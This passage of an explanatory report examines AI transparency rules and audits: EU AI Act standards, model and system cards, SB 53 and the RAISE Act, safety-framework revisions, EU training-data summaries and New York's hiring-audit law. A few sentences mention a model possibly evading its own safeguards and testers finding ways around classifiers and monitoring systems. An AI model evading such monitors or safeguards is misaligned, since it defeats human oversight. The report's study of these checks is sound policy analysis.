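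Recital 2 of the regulation offers some support for the view that the EU postponed the duties because they were unworkable without standards. It lists the late standards among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected, along with delays in setting up national oversight and conformity assessment arrangements. Recital 40 adds the lack of guidance and of common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can write itself. A country with no authority in place can't judge Alder's file, however well standardized it is. Because the standards and the authorities were both late, the postponement can't show how the law would have worked with only one of them missing.

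Politics played a part too. The Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to reduce regulatory burdens and make Europe more competitive. The final package also softened the duty to promote AI literacy among staff and gave concessions to more companies. Neither change depended on the standards being late.

The Commission's handling of common specifications is further evidence against the strong reading. In February 2026, less than six months before the duties were due to start, it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to write any, although it might issue guidance. If the law could not operate without an agreed technical text, the Commission would probably have been preparing a substitute. But it may have decided that it couldn't write a good one in time, or preferred to keep industry and other groups involved through the standards bodies.

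The effect of a missing standard also depends on the product. Alder can legally use its own methods and explain them in the technical file, though this takes more work and leaves it less certain. A biometric company without a complete set of standards or common specifications needs a notified body, so a shortage of those bodies could keep its product off the market. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements, and it can't use self-assessment if any requirement has neither.

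The recitals mostly describe inefficiency, in the form of higher costs and a risk that countries will interpret the same duties differently. Uneven interpretation could damage sorting, because Alder might fail in one country while identical software passed in another. But legislators did not say that authorities would be unable to judge products at all. By fixing the dates, they accepted that the duties might begin before every standard was ready. If the national authorities are working in December 2027 but some standards are still missing, the effect of their absence will be much easier to isolate.

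### Who should choose the measure?

A standard that defined "appropriate" would be open to a different objection. Suppose JTC 21 decided that hiring software must miss qualified men and women equally often. Alder and Birch would both meet that requirement on the 400 applications. If it required equal shortlisting rates instead, both would fail. Choosing between these measures requires a view of what fairness demands, and unelected committee members would be making that choice.

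The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* raised a concern about standards bodies making "broader discretionary choices" that affect fundamental rights. The inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that large technology companies dominated the standards work and that the public should be able to see the minutes, working papers and experts' affiliations. The group also wanted consultants to declare their clients.

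The Commission replied that seven of its officials were following the committee's work, that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that the European Parliament and national governments can object afterwards. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee because they would exclude AI developers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. It also argued that drafts don't become part of EU law until it cites them, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

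In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public consultation on each draft and to a website and newsletter that went beyond their usual practice. Their rules still restrict working documents to participating organisations. Outsiders can object to a proposed fairness measure during a public consultation, but they may not learn which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them.

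The Commission answered the charge that industry dominates JTC 21 by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence because the Commission holds no official statistics, the membership list omits professional affiliations, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time and money to write the drafts.

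The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman made no finding of maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The replies from the Commission and the standards bodies date from February, before the request was made, so they don't address it.

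Openness would help outsiders contest a committee's choice, but it wouldn't give the committee a mandate to choose. The objection is strongest against private bodies that choose a fairness measure or a pass threshold. It is much weaker against a common layout, or a rule that companies must publish the figures needed to calculate several measures. Elected lawmakers or a public authority could choose the measure and leave engineers to specify how to run the test.

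### When an update makes a new product

Alder's file describes the software as it was on the day of the assessment. If an unforeseen change to the software affects its compliance or changes its purpose, the Act calls this a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. A change of purpose is often easy to recognise, as it would be if Alder started selling its CV-screening tool for deciding which employees to dismiss.

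Without a pass threshold, it is harder to identify which changes affect compliance. Suppose the software misses 10 percent of qualified women when Alder assesses it, and three unplanned updates each add two percentage points, raising the rate to 16 percent. If the legal limit were 15 percent, the third update would clearly affect compliance. Under a duty to be appropriately accurate, Alder could decide after each update that a two-point change made no legal difference, while Birch could decide that it did.

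If software continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original technical file don't count as substantial modifications, so the provider doesn't have to repeat the conformity assessment after each one. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. An assessor would therefore need to see the limits on how the software may change and the tests that would detect when it exceeds them.

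If a customer substantially modifies Alder's software, the customer becomes its provider and takes over the legal duties, even though Alder wrote the file. The 2026 amendments require Alder to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing. If Alder's product relies on another company's general-purpose model, an update to that model could also alter the rankings without any change to Alder's code. The model's provider has separate duties under the Act.

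What counts as a new product will also determine which older systems are exempt from conformity assessment. Software on the market before 2 December 2027 doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date, a test that the Act's recitals treat as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one company sells its first copy in November 2027 and another launches identical software in January 2028, only the second needs a conformity assessment. The first can keep selling new copies to private employers without one as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

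## What audits of model cards and system cards find

Developers of general-purpose models have published model cards and system cards for years, so researchers can already study them, unlike the high-risk files. Audits have covered hundreds of these documents and about a hundred thousand published test results.

### How voluntary cards became legal evidence

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 while at Google, as Chae, Kim and colleagues recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, later built the card into its model pages. Standard templates have sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them blank. System cards extended the idea from the model to the released product, and no law required either document.

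California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some developers to publish the kind of information found in model cards and system cards. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, contains the full text. The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report giving its release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if the model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card that contains this information meets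 these requirements.

SB 53 doesn't name a test, a measure or a pass threshold. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own "frontier AI framework", which explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In the bill's opening findings, legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they standardized only a short list of required content. A California State Assembly committee analysis (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

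New York's version repeats these disclosure duties almost word for word and takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The violations are failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own framework. A company that wrote a lax framework, followed it and reported the results honestly would commit none of them. However, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to ask for common test details without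 a new law.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to disclose much more, though mostly in private. They agree to send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time they release a model that could pose systemic risks. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

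| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Model report under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only if assessing or reducing the risk requires it |
| Test results | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with the tasks, scoring and set-up, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
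| Outside evaluators | How far they were involved | Their reports, if confidentiality allows, or the reasons for using none |
| Choice of test | The developer's | The developer's, if the test is at least "state-of-the-art" |
| Danger threshold | The developer's | The developer's, usually as measurable levels of capability |

The EU report has detailed content requirements, but developers largely choose the test method and pass threshold. A developer may express a risk as a probability or as a word such as "moderate", so officials could struggle to compare two reports on the same danger even if both are complete. The EU does have a compulsory form for a different document, the public summary of a model's training data.

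### What the documents leave out

Auditors find three kinds of fault in published evidence. Information is missing if, for example, Alder doesn't report how many qualified women its hiring software misses. Results can't be compared if Alder reports shortlisting rates and Birch reports missed candidates. Results are unverified if both report that their software misses 10 percent of qualified women, but no outsider has repeated either test.

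Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found cards for 498 of them and safety-related fields for 376, but acceptable-use policies for only 106. Documentation differed between developers, but a model's popularity had almost no relation to how much its documentation covered safety and governance, so user demand is not producing a common standard.

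The study relied partly on keyword searches, which can't distinguish a test result from a general warning. Many safety sections warned that a model might produce harmful content but didn't describe any test. The share of cards with usable safety evidence is therefore probably well below the 75 percent that have safety fields.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) also tried to measure depth, by grading 100 Hugging Face cards on whether each topic was detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation and 60 percent mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20 percent covered how the model reaches its answers.

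The researchers then scored 50 models automatically. For each topic, a program searched the web for public documentation, and three language models voted on how complete it was. This cost less than $3 in total. Across all 50, the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points for their documentation of deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations, and 116 for child safety. The scores measure how much the program found, so a detailed but false account could still score well. They also depend on the weights the researchers gave each topic. The paper describes 23 subsections in its scoring scheme, but its table lists 36.

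The best-known audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has a broader scope. It scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators, from the size of the training data to the number of people using the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

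Part of that fall may reflect changes to the index rather than a loss of transparency. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM replaced or merged many indicators, raised the bar for several, added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and gathered the information itself for six companies, most of which had submitted no report. Scores fell at six companies that were in both editions, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), but the stricter indicators could explain some of this. At least one company, AI21 Labs, did become less transparent in some areas. It disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

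The previous year's rise from 37 to 58 also followed a change of method. The researchers had previously searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The companies evidently had much of this information, or could easily produce it, but hadn't published it before the researchers asked.

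The two audits disagree about xAI. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leading companies, at about 80 percent, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. In the first audit, safety tests and critical risks account for 45 percent of the points. In the second, 70 of the 100 indicators concern how a company built its model or what happens after release. Both rankings may be fair for what they measure, but a regulator looking for the least transparent company would reach opposite conclusions about xAI depending on which audit it used.

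Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. It also found that nobody has the standardized data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

These audits confirm the prediction that voluntary disclosure would be patchy. They don't test whether companies mostly publish flattering results, because the auditors recorded whether a topic appeared and how fully it was covered, not whether the results were favorable.

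### Why published results are hard to rank

*AI Transparency Atlas* reports that the 100 Hugging Face cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. This is a fairly mild problem, because an official could group the names by meaning with software that matches similar phrases, as Mamirov and colleagues did. Differences in how companies run their tests are much harder to undo.

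In their review of system cards from late 2025, Mamirov and colleagues describe cybersecurity stress tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and list cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, in Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5. For Google's Gemini 3, they mention sections on safety evaluation and "frontier safety" but don't single out a cyber test. These descriptions don't give officials a common score for comparing cyber risk across the three companies.

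Even a shared test wouldn't be enough if the companies ran it differently. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20 percent of attempts, and its safeguards block three-quarters of the successes, leaving 5 percent. If a tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any one of them works, the score rises for the same reason that extra tests gave a dangerous system more chances to pass. The same model could then earn any of these scores:

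| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 5% | 40% |
| Safeguards off | 20% | 89% |

If three companies with identical models each published the score from a different cell, the models would appear to differ greatly in danger. An official could correct for this only by knowing the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards behind each score. Even then, the correction would be rough, because real attempts at the same task aren't independent.

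Tools also matter, because a model that can run code and scan a network may complete an attack that it could otherwise only describe. The choice of human baseline affects how people read the score. A score of 40 percent looks alarming if novices score 10 percent and less so if experts score 80 percent, but a card might cite only one group.

Each company also decides what score counts as dangerous. Two companies could report 40 percent on the same test, run the same way, and reach different verdicts because one set its threshold at 30 percent and the other at 60 percent. An official who compared only the verdicts would be comparing how much risk each company tolerates.

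Published results rarely include enough detail to resolve these differences. *Evaluation Cards* assembled 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. None of the results for tests of agents, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, included the evaluation plan or the limits under which the model worked. Some of these details may be in documents that the project didn't process, but anyone using the collected results would have to look for them there.

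### When a company changes its own threshold

A company's reports may not even be comparable with its own earlier ones. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the developer had published some account of its changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of each material change from that account.

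For 30 percent of the 392 material changes, the account contained no sign of any change in that area. For another 34 percent, it mentioned the commitment or its general type but didn't describe what had happened to it. Zhu's headline figure of 64 percent "silent" changes combines the two groups, so it includes many changes that a careful reader would have known to look for.

One version of Google DeepMind's framework defined a danger level partly by whether AI was substantially accelerating research compared with the pace of 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and dropped the doubling. Google's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A model could meet one version's threshold but not the other's, or an evaluator might no longer be able to tell whether a model meets the threshold.

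Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes the 173 new commitments developers added. By the stricter measure, developers did not disclose 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Of these audits, this one comes closest to showing that companies disclose favourable news more readily, though it covers promises about testing, not test results.

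The study's main weakness is that no one besides Zhu independently coded the changes. Zhu used language models for the first pass and most of the reliability checks, then settled disagreements personally. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened but less well on whether the company had announced the change. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern.

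SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification can be general and doesn't have to list the changes. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction. Anthropic comes closest to this by publishing marked-up copies that show all edits for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

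### Results nobody has repeated

An outsider needs to know how to repeat a test to check a claim based on it. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5 percent of its combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting. Nearly 94 percent omitted the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and almost 96 percent omitted the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of these settings, while the outsiders reported 16.6 percent of them on average.

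An outsider can often run the test anyway by guessing the settings. But if the new score is lower, they can't tell whether the developer exaggerated its score or used a different set-up.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the model and benchmark pairs, though that party is often an outside organization. The developer was the only source for about 15 percent of results in tests of agents and less than 1 percent in safety benchmarks. On public safety benchmarks, then, a model usually has one independent result but lacks a second.

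How often organizations report different results depends on which results are compared. *Evaluation Cards* found that when more than one organization reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than 5 percent in only 7.2 percent of cases. Among 181 groups of results in which different organizations had used the same measure, however, 94 (51.9 percent) exceeded that threshold. The second figure has attracted more notice because it is among the paper's headline findings, but it comes from a small part of the collection and can't be applied to the rest. Some of the disagreement will also be random variation, which the 5 percent threshold doesn't account for.

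Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading company disclosures. Most companies described tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it had memorized the answers. Repeating the test wouldn't settle the question, because a model that had memorized them would score well again.

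Both American laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. To prove a violation, a prosecutor would need the evidence behind the statement. If a card only summarizes that evidence, the prosecutor may see no reason to investigate.

### Why developers hold back or report differently

Some of the reasons are practical. Good documentation takes staff time, and the people who know about training, safety and publicity usually work on separate teams. Mamirov and colleagues add that developers face several overlapping templates, none of which has authority over the others. A detailed card can also show competitors where the data came from or how the developer trained the model.

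Security is a stronger reason to withhold information in some cases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that companies use for their own research, sometimes before release. A public description of the safeguards could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade them. Disclosing how much computing power a company devotes to internal research could reveal its strategy and push rivals to move faster. Companies may also fear bad publicity if they disclose how little human supervision some models receive.

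Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that this won't remove the risk to a company's reputation, since a regulator may dislike what it learns, but that possibility is also a reason for oversight.

None of these concerns seems a good reason to omit the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were on. Those details take little space and would rarely help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. Secrecy is easier to justify for the questions in a biological test or for a method of getting around a safeguard.

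Companies also have better reasons to use different tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend two common benchmarks for measuring how well models can do AI research, but note that the best models may be close to the maximum score on both. When scores are that high, the benchmarks can no longer show which model is more capable. A developer that switches to a harder test provides more information about its own model, although its results become harder to compare with those of other developers.

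Incentives also affect how much companies disclose. Companies that prepared their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher than the others, and companies selling mainly to businesses scored higher than those selling to consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, publicity alone may prevent the worst disclosures but not lead companies to produce thorough ones.

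### What a regulator may know that the public doesn't

All these audits rely on public documents or on information that companies agreed to make public, so they can't show how much evidence a regulator holds. Two developers could each report in a system card only that a model passed a cyber test, even if one had given the AI Office a full record and the other very little.

The EU model report should include most of what is missing from the hacking example. Developers have to explain how they ran and scored each test and, where relevant, how the model compared with people. They also have to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. The AI Office may therefore be able to rank models that outsiders can't, although the tests and thresholds would still differ.

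Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something was removed but can't check whether the removal was justified.

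Evidence that companies give regulators privately can also be incomplete. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should report about internal use. A company could describe every task its models perform without supervision or send only a paragraph of general assurances, and the public could not tell which the regulator had received.

Some of the most useful checks happen outside these reporting duties. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American governments' AI testing institutes access to unreleased versions of classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. An employee of the evaluation organization METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses.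 A card can mention such work, but readers can't tell from the card whether the company fixed everything the testers found.

A gap in a public card therefore shows only that outsiders can't check a claim; others may still be able to. A thorough card doesn't show that a regulator has examined the evidence behind it. The AI Office is better placed than any of these auditors to find out how much the public documents leave out. Developers who sign the code must send the Office an unredacted copy of every update to their safety frameworks within five business days, so it could repeat Zhu's comparison for all of them without requesting new documents.

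## What happened when a common disclosure form was made compulsory

Voluntary model cards leave gaps that outsiders can't fill, and the simplest remedy is a form that every company has to complete. The EU now requires one for the data used to train general-purpose models. New York City's rule for hiring software also prescribes the measure of bias that employers must publish.

### The EU's training-data form

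Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so the form doesn't cover safety tests, but it can still show how companies behave when a form is compulsory.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page Word document in three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and covers the kinds of data, their rough quantity, the languages and the latest collection date. The second has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, users' data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers limits on text and data mining, and the removal of illegal content.

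The template allows some vagueness. Providers can tick a broad size band instead of giving a figure. They must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they crawled, though MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of that rule. Small companies need to list only 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Some datasets obtained privately from third parties need only a general description unless they are publicly known.

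The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it for another year. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told reporters that month that they were still working to understand the requirements. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) again reported no summaries from the leading developers.

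Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported 39 summaries, 38 of which the lab had graded. By early December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, including some from all six large developers. Some of the increase came from new models and a longer search. But the legal duty was the same in January as in August, so the approaching penalties probably explain much of the increase.

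The lab judged that 20 models were missing a summary in August and 46 in December, not counting models whose deadline is August 2027. One summary can cover several models, so these figures don't give an exact compliance rate.

### Completed fields with little information

In August the average grades were mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The lab's examples show how a company can complete a field without giving readers what they need:

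| Subject | What providers should disclose | What the lab found |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | The model versions covered and the latest date of data collection | Google used one summary for a broad family of models; Anthropic wrote only that "some data" dated from before a certain point |
| Public datasets | The large datasets used | Most providers named Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but not the version |
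| Crawled websites | The domains and the names of the crawlers, the programs that collect pages | No provider listed the domains; some, including Mistral, left out the crawlers' names |
| Illegal content | The measures taken to remove it | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a filtering method; xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material |

These omissions matter to the people the form is meant to help. A novelist can't work out which pages were in the training data without knowing which version of Common Crawl was used, and a newspaper can't block a crawler without knowing its name.

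The Phi-4 document shows how an answer can fill a field without addressing the question. To the question of whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model, the answer was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft intended the document as its legal summary, but they graded it anyway, giving it a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

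### How far to trust the grades

The graders score each of 242 items as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), then multiply the score by a weight. The weight is 1 for questions about the latest collection date, for example, and 20 for those about the list of large public datasets. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade.

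A grade of C doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The graders treat optional fields as compulsory to reward extra disclosure, so a provider can meet every legal requirement and still lose marks. In the January assessment, one person scored each summary and then verified the score with a second person, which is a weaker check than two independent gradings. The totals also don't match the averaging method described in the paper. The eight transparency scores for Hugging Face's SmolLM average 86 percent, but its published total is 82.5 percent.

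High grades also have limits. Some items concern whether a provider left out any large public dataset, which graders can rarely tell from public documents. Bria AI scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data. This requires little further disclosure, and the graders exclude questions that don't apply.

The lab also has a point of view, as the researchers wanted to support enforcement of the Act. Mozilla funded the study and employs one of its authors. The campaign group Open Future had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on proposals for the template, and criticised the official version in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). The lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations, but incomplete answers could also come from confusion or caution about lawsuits. It is easier to establish whether a summary contains a list of domains,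 because anyone can open it and check.

By December, 46 of the 64 graded summaries had a C or C+ for transparency. All the A grades went to smaller organisations, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. No model from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI scored above C+. Organisations can therefore complete the form well, at least if they have less to hide or fewer sources to describe.

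Theory predicted that a compulsory form would produce both blank answers and unwelcome disclosures. There were blank answers, but the lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training.

### How officials and providers responded

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said these companies included developers that hadn't published the disclosure form or had ignored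 informal questions.

A company that doesn't answer a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is greater. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the four providers that had published labelled summaries. Only the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the Apertus models, had responded by the time they wrote. It accepted the criticisms and planned to address them in its next summary. The lab later gave Apertus v1.5 a B+ for transparency, below the original's A.

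### New York's common metric

Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city also prescribes the main measure, the impact ratio. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains, this compares each group with the one that the tool selects most often:

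Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

In the earlier example, the software shortlisted 50 percent of men and 25 percent of women, so the impact ratio for women is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. Auditors must also calculate ratios by race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but American employers often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule, and a lower figure may prompt a discrimination inquiry.

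With this metric, Alder and Birch would both have to report 0.5, so the authority would no longer mistake identical products for different ones. But the ratio doesn't account for who is qualified. If the software shortlisted 100 women, including only 25 of the 50 qualified ones, it would score a perfect 1.0 while missing half the qualified women but only 10 percent of the qualified men. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls the metric limited and misleading as a test of fairness, but acknowledges that it is practical because an employer can calculate it without knowing which applicants were suitable.

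For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half the men and half the women are above the median, but the top 40 applicants are all men. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, yet an employer who interviews only the top 40 will see no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Local Law 144* that such a measure can't reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, which carries out these audits.

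### When employers decide whether the law applies

The choice of metric mattered less than who had to publish it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites and job pages of 391 employers in late 2023. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

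The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. The sample also came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole city.

Many employers could also decide that the law didn't cover them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives Alder's score a weight of 40 percent and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each. The score counts for most, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer changes the weights to 35 percent each for the score and the interview and 30 percent for the work sample, the score only ties for the most weight, and the law may no longer apply to the same software. Of the 26 employers that answered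 the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them. The researchers put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

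The published results look favourable, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, but auditors in the interviews thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each tool has many ratios and a single one below 0.8 violates the rule, and the 386 ratios came from just 13 distinct reports. Still, the interviews give direct evidence that some companies withheld audits.

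As in Dye's analysis, readers can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. A common metric doesn't help if an employer can avoid reporting it without revealing that it has used the tool.

### One city, two counts

Officials struggled with the same uncertainty. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller, in a December 2025 audit, called enforcement "ineffective" and found the city's compliance reviews inaccurate. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

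The 17 were possible violations, and the state auditors may have read the law more broadly. Still, two public bodies that reviewed the same companies under the same law reached very different counts. In a press release reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city also relied on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make about software they don't know exists. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

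### Effects on the four tests

Comparison improved modestly. Maynard, who runs a personal website, compared EU summaries for 11 models from seven providers and converted their size bands into ranks. Shared fields made this much easier than it would be with free-form model cards, but the ranks are only a rough guide to how much data each company used. In New York, anyone can rank two published ratios, but a difference may reflect who applied to each employer, and auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data.

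Neither form did much to sort AI systems by risk. New York doesn't judge whether a tool's impact ratio is acceptable, and the same software can be covered at one employer and exempt at another. The EU form doesn't sort models by risk at all.

The EU made more progress on enforcement because it has a firmer rule on who must file. The duty begins when a provider puts a general-purpose model on the European market, which is usually public knowledge. The AI Accountability Lab could therefore name 46 models that appeared to lack a summary, and officials could ask their developers why. Nobody could compile a similar list of employers in New York. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and collecting all the reports in one place.

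Even the EU rule is unclear in some cases. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, the company may not have to publish a separate summary, though the lab thinks models this capable should each have one.

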